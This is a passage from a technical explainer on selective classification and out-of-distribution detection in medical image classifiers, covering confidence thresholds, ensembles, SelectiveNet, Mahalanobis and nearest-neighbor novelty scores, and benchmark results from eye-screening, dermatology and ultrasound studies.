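The confidence score that requires the least computation is the highest softmax probability, which the model has already computed. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that none of the common alternatives outperformed it across a range of realistic causes of error, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none did so consistently across medical datasets.

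If developers choose the threshold by looking at error rates on test cases, the score only has to rank errors near the bottom. If they take the threshold directly from Chow's rule, the score also has to be calibrated.

Improving calibration often doesn't improve how a model ranks cases by confidence. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides the model's raw outputs by one constant before the softmax step, which makes every confidence score more or less extreme. This never changes the order of the cases when there are two categories, and changes it only slightly when there are more. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories, calibration improved but the ranking came hardly any closer to perfect.

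An ensemble changes how cases are ranked by confidence. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their probabilities, so the result is less extreme when the networks disagree about a case. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, ensembles of five networks closed more of the gap than any other method they compared. One reason may be that a single network's ranking depends partly on chance. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) compares 50 networks trained independently in the same way and finds that their risk–coverage curves differ, especially at low coverage.

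Disagreement between models can also serve as an uncertainty score. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, fitted a simple model of heart disease to 1,000 random resamplings of one dataset. Two patients had fairly similar average predicted risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviations of their predictions were 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points. The averages alone would not reveal this difference in stability.

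Training and running five networks takes five times as much compute as one. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that avoids the extra training. It saves copies of a single network as it learns and abstains on cases where the late copies still disagree with the final network's answer.

A change that improves how a model ranks cases by confidence can also worsen its calibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared the better of two networks with the average of both on 917 images of cervical cells. Averaging cut the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.0045 to 0.0022 and raised the share of images the model could classify, most confident first, before its first error from 18.3% to 72.8%. But the average gap between confidence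 and accuracy grew from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points, and the number of abnormal cells classified as normal rose from 10 to 14.

The halved AURC partly illustrates Traub and colleagues' complaint. Moving one error out of 917 from the 18% mark to the 73% mark lowers the area by about 0.0015, most of the total fall of 0.0023. The improvement is probably real, since it appears in all five of the study's test splits, but the halving makes it look larger than a clinic would find it.

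Training choices can also damage the ranking. Label smoothing, a popular technique, trains a network to give the correct category slightly less than 100% probability and split the rest among the others. It tends to raise accuracy, but Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it makes the network's confidence less useful for rejecting errors. A developer who chooses models by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that abstains badly.

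### Training a network to abstain

Instead of adding a threshold to a finished classifier, developers can make abstention part of the training. *Deep Gamblers*, a 2019 method by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), adds an extra "abstain" category and treats each case as a bet. The network divides its stake among the real categories and the extra one. Money on the correct category pays o times the stake, money on "abstain" comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. Training maximizes the average of:

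$$\log(o \cdot p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{abstain}})$$

Here p_true is the share placed on the correct category. Placing everything on "abstain" scores log 1, which is zero. Placing everything on the correct category scores log o, and placing it all on a wrong one scores minus infinity. The payoff o must lie between 1 and the number of categories, because the best strategy is always to abstain below that range and never to abstain above it.

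SelectiveNet gives one network three outputs. The prediction head gives the answer. The selection head produces a number g between 0 and 1 for each case, and the program answers if g is above 0.5. An auxiliary head, which developers discard after training, also predicts the answer but has to do so for every case. The quantity that training minimizes, called the loss, is:

$$L = \alpha\left[\hat{r} + \lambda \max(0,\ t - \hat{\varphi})^2\right] + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{aux}}$$

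$$\hat{\varphi} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell_i\, g_i}{\hat{\varphi}}$$

Here m is the number of training cases, and ℓᵢ is the prediction head's error on case i. The selective risk r̂ gives more weight to cases with a higher g. The coverage φ̂ is the average of g, and t is the coverage the developer wants. If coverage falls below t, the loss includes a penalty of λ(t − φ̂)². Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so a network with a target of 80% and an actual coverage of 70% incurs a penalty of 32 × 0.1², or 0.32. Without the penalty, the network could reduce its loss by selecting almost no cases.

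The last term is the auxiliary head's average error on all cases, and α, set to 0.5, balances the two parts. Without the auxiliary head, the network would start ignoring the cases it found hard before it had learned useful features, and could end up ignoring the wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 2.43%, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. However, SelectiveNet needs a separate training run for each target coverage.

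The experiment also showed that thresholds set on training data can miss their target coverage. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% this way, SelectiveNet answered 80% of new pictures and the softmax method only 64%. Networks are more confident on pictures they have trained on, so a threshold that accepts three-quarters of those accepts a smaller share of new ones. Setting the threshold on separate pictures, which don't need labels, fixes this.

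Later work casts doubt on the value of learned selection. *Towards Better Selective Classification* argues that training with selection heads or abstain categories helps because it happens to produce a better classifier. It gets better results by ignoring the trained selector and using the classifier's own scores. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) reports that, with errors held to about 2% on CIFAR-10, a plain softmax threshold covered 75.1% of images, compared with 74.2% for *Deep Gamblers* and 73.0% for SelectiveNet.

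More recent methods concentrate on the score. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Applied to abstention, it implies that the best possible score is a ratio:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

A model can decide whether to abstain on an input by comparing how common similar inputs are among the cases it gets right with how common they are among the cases it gets wrong. It abstains when the ratio of the first to the second falls below a threshold. Of all rules that decline the same share of correct answers, this one lets through the fewest errors. Nobody knows the two quantities exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them from how close the input lies to training cases the model classified correctly and to those it got wrong. They then add the margin, the difference between the model's two highest raw scores.

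On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the combination lowered one model's AURC from 0.091 with softmax to 0.040. The margin alone lowered it to 0.048, so most of the gain came from the simplest part. For a model with two categories, such as the eye-screening one, the margin ranks cases in the same order as softmax, so it would add nothing. On a set of product reviews, the best combination lowered the AURC only from 0.122 to 0.119. The method also needs enough misclassified training cases to measure distances from, and some networks make very few errors on their training data.

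*COVER* (2026), a method for classifying sleep stages, trains a score to accept as many cases as possible at one chosen error rate, rather than to rank every case well. This suits a clinic that has already decided how many errors it can tolerate.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a model's owner can abuse confidence scores by making the model artificially uncertain about chosen cases while keeping its accuracy high. A company could then deny people a service and cite the model's uncertainty as the reason.

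### Does a threshold catch unfamiliar patients?

Kompa and colleagues expect uncertainty to help with patients unlike the training data. Their example is a model that locates organs in a scan and meets a patient with situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored. Such a patient, they write, should produce a highly uncertain prediction. The reasoning behind this hope has three premises:

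1. A model has learned little about patients unlike those in its training data.
2. Where a model has learned little, its confidence is low.
3. The program abstains whenever confidence is low.

If all three assumptions hold, the program abstains on unfamiliar patients without a separate detector. The threshold guarantees that the program abstains when confidence is low, and a model has probably learned little about patients it never saw. The assumption most likely to fail is that the model's confidence will be low for patients it has learned little about.

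Some models' uncertainty grows as a case moves away from the training data. In linear regression, for example, the standard range of error around a prediction widens with distance from the average training case, for the same reason that leverage grows in the chemists' formula. But an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far a case is from the boundary between categories, not how far it is from the training data.

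One of Liu and colleagues' experiments has a layout that makes this easy to see. They trained a network to separate two overlapping clouds of points, centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For clouds of this shape, if both are equally common, the exact probability that a point (x, y) belongs to the first is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x + y)}}$$

p is 98% at the center of the first cloud and above 99.9999% at (5, 5), far from nearly all the data. It is 50% at (5, −5), which is just as far from the middle of the data. Liu and colleagues placed their unfamiliar test points around (5, −5), and their network rejected them as readily as points on the boundary. But these points lie on the extended boundary, where even a perfect classifier would give the two clouds equal probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the network would reject unfamiliar points at (5, 5).

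Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers and otherwise only multiplies and adds. It therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every category's raw number changes at a constant rate in any given direction. An input moving steadily outward in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the raw numbers change at fixed, different rates, so the gap between the highest and the rest grows without limit, and softmax turns that gap into a confidence approaching 100%.

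The proof assumes only that no two categories have identical slopes in that region. Raising the threshold does not help, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap it divides by a constant keeps growing without limit.

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so a picture can't move indefinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore tested real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of the same kind and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its categories. Confidence fell, as Kompa and colleagues would expect, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures still accepted 78% of the house numbers.

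Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on images of random noise and slightly altered versions of those images. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training pictures, average confidence stayed at 76%. Medical cases from outside the validated population are more likely to resemble the training images in this way. A child's retina, for example, looks far more like an adult's than random noise does.

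A related weakness of Chow's rule is that it assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Developers can tune these thresholds to correct for errors they can measure. In an untested population, they have no outcomes to tune with, and a score that meant a 90% probability in the validation data may mean 70% there. Ensembles have the same limit, since networks trained on the same data can all be wrong at once. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap from a perfect ranking widened as they distorted the test images more.

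### The five patients with a confidence threshold

Suppose the eye-screening model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8. The borderline adult scores 0.75, so the clinic sends his photograph to an ophthalmologist. The threshold works as intended for him because the validation data included people like him. The model's makers can count how many errors the threshold prevents and how many correct answers it blocks.

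The model might give the nine-year-old a score of 0.97, but nobody knows how often that score is right for children. The age check from the declared boundary has to stop this case, because a score that high may pass the threshold.

The untested camera's unfamiliar colors could bring the two scores closer together, making the model abstain more often, or they could push every picture toward the same answer. A clinic that changes cameras should watch its coverage, since a sudden drop or rise suggests a problem, but steady coverage would not prove that the answers were still accurate.

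Blurring a retinal photograph can erase the tiny hemorrhages that mark early disease. The blurred image may then look like a healthy retina and receive a confident "no diabetic retinopathy". The sharpness check should therefore stay in place even if the model's confidence score is high.

The woman with the rare eye disease may get the same answer with a confidence of 0.97, and that answer may be correct. If it is, Chow's rule does not penalize it, because the rule penalizes an answer only when the label is wrong. Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would give her this answer, so raising the confidence threshold is the wrong fix for her case.

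## Detecting inputs unlike the reference data

A confidence threshold misses a case that lies far from the training data but also far from the boundary between categories. To catch it, a program needs a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the reference data. If the score is too high, the program abstains or flags the case. Most novelty scores are post-hoc methods, meaning developers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

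The reference data are usually the training set, which may be broader than the validated population. If the developers of the eye-screening model had trained it on some children's photographs but tested it only on adults, a nine-year-old's photograph would resemble the reference data even though nobody had measured the model's accuracy on children.

### Distance from familiar cases

Most methods compare pictures by their features, which are the numbers a network computes in its inner layers. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel. Just before its last step, a typical network has reduced a picture to a few hundred or a few thousand features, and pictures that it treats alike have similar features.

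The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from the center of a category, relative to how widely the category's own members spread. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, give the standard formula:

$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here φ(x) is the new picture's list of features, μ_c is the average list for training pictures in category c, and Σ describes how widely the features spread around those averages and which vary together. The program calculates the distance to every category and uses the smallest as the novelty score. The formula closely resembles the chemists' leverage, but it uses network features instead of molecular descriptors and has a separate center for each category.

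Suppose the eye-screening network had only two features. Healthy photographs center on (0, 0) and photographs with retinopathy on (12, 0). In both groups, the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1, respectively. The distance of a photograph at (a, b) from the healthy center is then a²/9 + b².

A photograph at (6, 0) is halfway between the centers, with a distance of 4 from each. A photograph at (0, 4) has a distance of 16 from the healthy center and 32 from the other, so its novelty score is 16. If the features follow bell curves, about 95% of familiar photographs score below 6. A threshold of 6 therefore passes the photograph at (6, 0) and stops the one at (0, 4), even though the one at (0, 4) is closer to a center in straight-line distance. This is because familiar photographs often differ by 6 on the first feature but almost never by 4 on the second.

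A confidence threshold would do the opposite. If the two categories are equally common, the exact probability of "healthy" is 50% at (6, 0) and 99.97% at (0, 4).

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each category forms a single rounded cloud. If healthy photographs formed two separate clouds, their center would lie in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar picture there would look normal. Nearest-neighbor distance avoids this problem. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods on medical images, describes the usual version. The program stores the features of the training pictures, scaled to the same overall length, and measures how far the new picture is from its k-th closest neighbor. With k set to 10, a picture looks familiar only if at least ten training pictures are nearby, so one mislabeled picture has little effect. But the program has to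 store and search all those features.

### The energy score and density models

The energy score uses only the classifier's raw numbers, s₁ to sₙ. In its simplest form it is:

$$E(x) = -\log\left(e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}\right)$$

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Raw classifier outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax scores as −6, −9 and −10, but their energies are −4.07 and 5.93. Higher energy means less support for any of the classifier's categories, so the second input looks more novel.

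The energy score takes little compute, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the network's raw outputs (logits) are low for unfamiliar images. In a ReLU network, the largest logit can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data, and the energy score will then make a very unusual input look increasingly familiar.

A more direct approach is to train a separate network, called a density model, to estimate how likely any given picture is, based on the training pictures. The program then declines any picture whose estimated likelihood is low. Researchers had proposed this by 1994.

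Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low likelihood under a model can fail badly. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a typical new CIFAR-10 picture.

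The same thing happened with two other types of density model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* describes the pattern as most likely when the foreign pictures are "simpler" than the training pictures.

A biased coin helps explain how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. But nearly every real sequence has around 600 heads, so anyone who saw 1,000 should suspect that somebody had switched the coin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that density models fail for this reason, and that programs should check whether a likelihood is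 typical rather than high. The paper's test worked in several cases where plain density had failed.

In eye screening, the concern is that a density model might rate a blurred photograph as more normal than a sharp one, because blur simplifies the image by removing detail.

### Far and near cases

A chest X-ray sent to an eye-screening program should be easy to detect. Researchers call this a far case, and an eye disease missing from the program's labels a near case. Far cases occur in practice. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye among the images that can end up in a retinal-imaging workflow.

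A detector tested only on inputs very unlike its reference data can look much better than it is. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy at telling 50 brain scans from 50 other images, which included everyday photographs and X-rays. The only error was a brain scan wrongly rejected. The paper acknowledges that CT scans of the brain or damaged MRI scans would have been a harder test. *CLASP* (2026) uses a more demanding test set for chest X-rays, which includes everyday photographs, X-rays of children, and diseases missing from the labels.

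Gutbrod and colleagues built three medical benchmarks from 14 datasets and ran 24 post-hoc methods on them:

- **Tissue slides (MIDOG).** The classifier identifies dividing cells in one type of tumor. Near cases are other tumors, some of them from dogs, and far cases are cervical cells and breast samples prepared with different stains.
- **Surgery videos (PhaKIR).** The classifier recognizes instruments used in gallbladder operations. Near cases show different instruments or other abdominal operations, and far cases show bowel polyps and eye surgery.
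- **Brain scans (OASIS-3).** The classifier separates people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. Near cases are strokes, tumors and CT scans, and far cases are scans of the heart and abdomen.

These are the AUROCs of five methods on the near cases, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Novelty score | Tissue slides | Surgery videos | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
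| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Scores based on the classifier's output were close to useless. An AUROC of 0.40 means that unfamiliar pictures usually scored as more normal than familiar ones. The surgery classifier, for example, averaged 79% confidence when it labeled a familiar instrument a "grasper", but 94% when it gave the same label to robotic instruments operating on pigs. It seems to have used "grasper" for any instrument that did not clearly fit another label.

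The many-layer Mahalanobis method did best by a wide margin, but on tissue slides it mostly detected changes in how a laboratory had made the image, which show up in a network's early layers as differences in color and edges. Its AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for five groups of slides that differed from the reference data in scanner or staining as well as tumor type, but 0.72 and 0.74 for two groups that differed only in tumor type. It also reached 0.99 or better on familiar tumors from two unfamiliar scanners. A similar detector in an eye clinic might flag images from the untested camera but miss the woman with the rare disease.

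The method combines the distances from different layers using weights that developers tune on example outliers. In this test, those examples came from the same datasets as the near cases, which also gave the method an advantage.

Gutbrod and colleagues found that scores based on features tended to do better than scores based on the classifier's output on medical pictures, but worse on ImageNet, the standard collection of everyday photographs. They suggest that medical pictures vary less and have fewer categories, which may make their features cluster more tightly. ViM, which uses both features and output, did best overall, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on near medical cases and 0.72 on ImageNet.

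### Results from 2026

Later results support the warning about rankings but not the simple rule about which type of score suits which pictures. Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 existing methods on everyday, medical and industrial pictures. The many-layer Mahalanobis method averaged 0.98 on the medical benchmarks but 0.54 on ImageNet. The one-layer version, which also relies on features, scored 0.90 on ImageNet, compared with 0.78 for the highest softmax score. Developers therefore can't safely choose a detector by its general ranking or by the type of score it uses.

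They also showed that tuning on example outliers is risky because the best layer weights depend on which outliers are used. Those weights were higher for early layers with some medical examples and for late layers with ImageNet, and weights tuned on one set of examples could work poorly on another.

Their own method, PRISM, avoids this tuning. It joins features from early and late layers into one list and finds the 512 directions in which familiar pictures vary most. It then multiplies a picture's Mahalanobis distance within those directions by a measure of how much of its features lies outside them. PRISM averaged 0.95 on the medical benchmarks, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method that used no example outliers, and added less than 1% to the running time for all but the smallest batches. These averages mix near and far cases, so they probably overstate how well PRISM would detect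 a rare disease in an otherwise ordinary picture.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a different weakness. They trained a skin lesion classifier on photographs without ink marks, then tested whether 40 detection methods flagged photographs with ink. Most did better when the ink was red, like the lesions, than when it was black, green or purple. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis method was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

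The missed marks mattered because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. The team also digitally recolored the color charts in some photographs. Most methods still did worse when the chart's color was unlike a lesion's, so the color itself caused the difference.

A likely explanation is that the Mahalanobis formula discounts differences along directions in which familiar pictures already vary widely, as it did for the photograph at (6, 0). Color varies a lot among ordinary skin photographs, so even a large change in color may add little to the score. Removing the most color-sensitive directions before calculating the score narrowed the gap for several methods.

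### Training with example outliers

Developers who have some unfamiliar pictures can use them to train the classifier itself. Outlier exposure trains the network to give the right answer on familiar pictures and to spread its probability evenly across the categories on unfamiliar ones. With 26 categories, the ideal output for an unfamiliar picture is about 3.8% for each. Developers hope the network will also give low-confidence outputs for other kinds of unfamiliar pictures. A simpler alternative is to add a "none of these" category and train the network to put all the unfamiliar pictures there.

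Roy, Ren and colleagues developed a more elaborate version for skin disease in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021). Their data came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii and covered 225 conditions. They used the 26 most common, each with at least 100 cases, as the classifier's normal categories. The other 199 were too rare for it to learn individually. They used 68 of these for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for testing, so every rare condition in the test was new to the classifier.

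Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives each of the 68 rare training conditions its own category. The quantity that training minimizes has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

The fine part penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the exact condition, and the coarse part for giving a low total probability to the correct group, common or rare. A new case's novelty score is the sum of the probabilities of all 68 rare conditions. A photograph of a condition absent from training might get 40% for eczema and 10% for each of six rare conditions. Eczema would be the most likely single answer, but the novelty score would be 60%.

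The table compares single networks built on the same starting model. The last column is their accuracy on the common conditions:

| Method | AUROC for rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Highest softmax score | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One "none of these" category | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare categories, fine part only | 0.783 | 75.6% |
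| 68 rare categories, both parts (λ = 0.1) | 0.794 | 74.0% |

The coarse part helps only in small amounts. With λ at 1, the AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. The Mahalanobis distance performed worst here, probably because some conditions had too few examples to estimate reliably how 512 features vary together.

The method worked much better when the training outliers were more varied. With 17 rare conditions the AUROC was 0.731, barely better than using none, and with 34 it was 0.774. It was still rising at 68, so adding more conditions would probably help further. This makes the method promising for the woman with the rare eye disease, provided the developers can find photographs of many other eye diseases, which would not need to include hers.

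An ensemble of five varied networks raised the AUROC to 0.83. The AUROC was 0.89 for conditions that can cause permanent impairment or death if untreated, though there were only 64 such cases. An AUROC of 0.83 still leaves a lot of overlap, and catching 95% of the rare conditions meant also flagging 61% of the common ones.

Roy and colleagues then assigned a penalty of 1 to each wrong answer and 0.5 to each common condition on which the program abstained. The total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare conditions. However, rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the original collection. At 20%, abstentions on common conditions would make up more of the total penalty, so the best threshold would be less strict.

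### Choosing a threshold without examples

Developers can collect only the kinds of outliers they can think of and find. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study whether an algorithm can learn to detect classes it never saw in training in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In the learning theory they use, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will very probably come close to the best possible performance. They prove that in some settings no algorithm can do this.

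Suppose clinics A and B use the same reference data. Clinic A has many patients with a disease missing from that data, and their photographs look like an unusual 2% of the reference photographs. Clinic B has no such patients. The best detector for clinic A flags photographs of this kind, while the best detector for clinic B accepts them. An algorithm that learns only from the reference data has to produce the same detector for both clinics, so it will be wrong for at least one.

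Fang and colleagues point out that some of the conditions behind their theorems may not hold in practice. For instance, if the only unfamiliar images are chest X-rays, they will not overlap with retinal photographs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a looser definition, called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this definition lets the amount of data needed depend on the situation, instead of requiring one amount that is enough for every situation. But a clinic that doesn't know what its unfamiliar cases look like can't easily tell whether it has enough data.

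Developers can still set a threshold using only familiar cases, because these determine the false-flag rate. According to Krumpl and colleagues, a typical threshold passes 95% of familiar cases. For example, developers could take 1,000 familiar photographs that the network did not train on, rank them by novelty score, and set the threshold so that the 50 most novel are above it. The false-flag rate on new patients from the same population will then usually be between about 4% and 6%. With only 100 photographs, it could easily be between 2% and 10%.

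A clinic can set the false-flag rate according to how many flagged pictures it has time to review. If it photographs 400 people a day and its ophthalmologist has time to read 20 extra pictures, the rate can be at most 5%, and must be lower if the clinic expects many genuinely unfamiliar cases.

This procedure doesn't show what share of outside cases the detector will catch. The same threshold might reject every chest X-ray but hardly any images of rare eye diseases. Developers can get some idea by testing the detector on groups they know to be outside the reference data, such as children or people photographed with other cameras. They should keep these groups out of the tuning and report results for each one separately, because an average over easy and hard groups could hide a complete failure on one of them.

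### Why most flags can be false

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false flags when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 cases, of which 1% are outside the validated population. The detector catches 70% of those and has a false-flag rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Inside | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

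Of the 565 flags, 70 (12%) are correct. The false-flag rate would have to fall to 0.7%, with no drop in the catch rate, for half the flags to be correct.

If 20% of cases were unfamiliar, as in the dermatology collection, the same detector would raise 1,400 correct flags and 400 false ones, so 78% of its flags would be correct. AUROC is the same in both situations because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar cases are. Benchmarks can therefore mislead readers about what staff will experience. In the tissue-slide benchmark, the average unfamiliar dataset was 24 times the size of the familiar test set, but Gutbrod and colleagues expect unfamiliar cases to be rare in clinics.

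A detector can be worth using even when 88% of its flags are false. This one reduces the share of cases the model answers that are outside the validated population from 1% to 0.3%. Whether that justifies 565 reviews depends on what a review costs and how often the model is wrong about the flagged cases. Its error rate on those cases may be close to its error rate on the rest.

The 30 undetected cases out of the 100 will probably be mostly those that closely resemble the reference data, such as an unlisted disease in a sharp photograph from the right camera. The clinic will receive the model's answers for them without any warning.

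## Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong are different properties

The detector in that example flagged 70 of the 100 outside cases, but the model might have been right about most of those 70. The model might also have been wrong about some of the 9,405 familiar cases that the detector did not flag. Novelty and confidence scores do not measure whether an answer is right, and a clinic usually cannot know whether it is right when the result comes back.

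### Eight kinds of case

The three properties can occur in any combination. This table gives an example of each from eye screening, assuming that both checks work as intended:

| Like the reference data? | Confident? | Right? | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A sharp photograph of an adult's healthy retina | Nothing, and nothing should |
| Yes | Yes | No | An adult with one tiny hemorrhage that the model misses | Nothing |
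| Yes | No | Yes | Borderline signs, read correctly | Confidence threshold, which loses a correct answer |
| Yes | No | No | Borderline signs, misread | Confidence threshold |
| No | Yes | Yes | A nine-year-old's healthy retina, correctly cleared | Novelty score, which loses a correct answer |
| No | Yes | No | A child's shiny retinal membrane, mistaken for diabetic damage | Novelty score |
| No | No | Yes | Odd colors from an untested camera, read correctly | Either, which loses a correct answer |
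| No | No | No | A badly blurred photograph of a diseased eye, wrongly cleared | Either |

The sixth row is the main reason to add a novelty score to a confidence threshold, and the fifth row is its price.

A score that works well for one task can work badly for another. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) adds a third task to the usual two, finding inputs whose verdict of familiar or unfamiliar would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of reference data. The ranking of scores by performance on this task was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking at finding the classifier's errors.

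How useful either check is therefore depends on where a model's errors fall in the table.

### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays from new places

In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy on photographs from the United States and tested it on photographs from India, which differed in patients, cameras, image quality and mix of disease. They then simulated a clinic that refers the cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor, and measured how well the network did on the rest.

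Overall, the unfamiliar photographs were not much harder. With no referrals, the model had an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 86% on the Indian photographs, compared with 0.87 and 89% on new American ones. A perfect novelty detector would have declined every Indian photograph, including the 86% that the model classified correctly.

The network's confidence was a poor indicator of which Indian photographs it had misclassified. The AUROC on the remaining photographs was 0.91 after the clinic referred half of them and 0.82 after it referred 70%, so the network ranked photographs worst where its confidence was highest. Referral still improved accuracy on the Indian photographs, which averaged 90% across all referral rates, four points higher than with no referrals. The gain on the American photographs was six points, so referral removed fewer errors on the Indian ones than the clinic would expect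 from the American results.

The trouble came from false positives. When the network missed disease, its confidence was usually low, so referral caught those cases. But it diagnosed retinopathy with high confidence in many healthy Indian eyes, sometimes with higher confidence than it had in any healthy eye it correctly cleared. As the clinic referred more cases, these false positives made up a larger share of the remaining healthy eyes.

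Better estimates of uncertainty did not solve this. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and looks at how much the answers vary, left the same steep drop. Two other methods did work:

- **Split referral** ranks the "disease" and "no disease" answers separately and refers the same share of each. If the network reports disease in 400 of 1,000 photographs and the clinic refers half, the doctor gets the 200 least confident "disease" answers and the 300 least confident "no disease" answers. This raised the AUROC, averaged over all referral rates, from 0.87 to 0.96.
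- **Domain-adversarial training** also gives the network unlabeled Indian photographs and penalizes it for using features that reveal which country a photograph came from. This raised the average to 0.98.

In the chest X-ray experiment, networks trained on one large collection were tested on another for five conditions. For three of them, performance did not rise steadily as more cases were referred. The same two methods helped again, but less, raising the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88. Software had extracted the diagnoses from written reports, in different ways for the two collections, so some apparent errors may be labeling errors.

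Both methods need a batch of images from the new place, although nobody has to label them. They could help a clinic that has just bought an untested camera, but they can't do much for a single unusual patient.

### Fetal ultrasound

In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) separated the detection of unfamiliar images from the detection of errors more directly. They trained their main classifier on about 9,000 fetal ultrasound images to identify whether each showed the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They trained other networks on the same images to identify the scanner, the type of image or the mother's body mass index group. For each of these four tasks, they used eight ways of measuring uncertainty and five random starts for each way, which made 160 networks in total.

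The first test was to distinguish the original images from images taken at another site with similar machines or in African clinics with less advanced ones. Networks trained to identify the scanner did best with almost every uncertainty measure, ahead of those trained for the main task.

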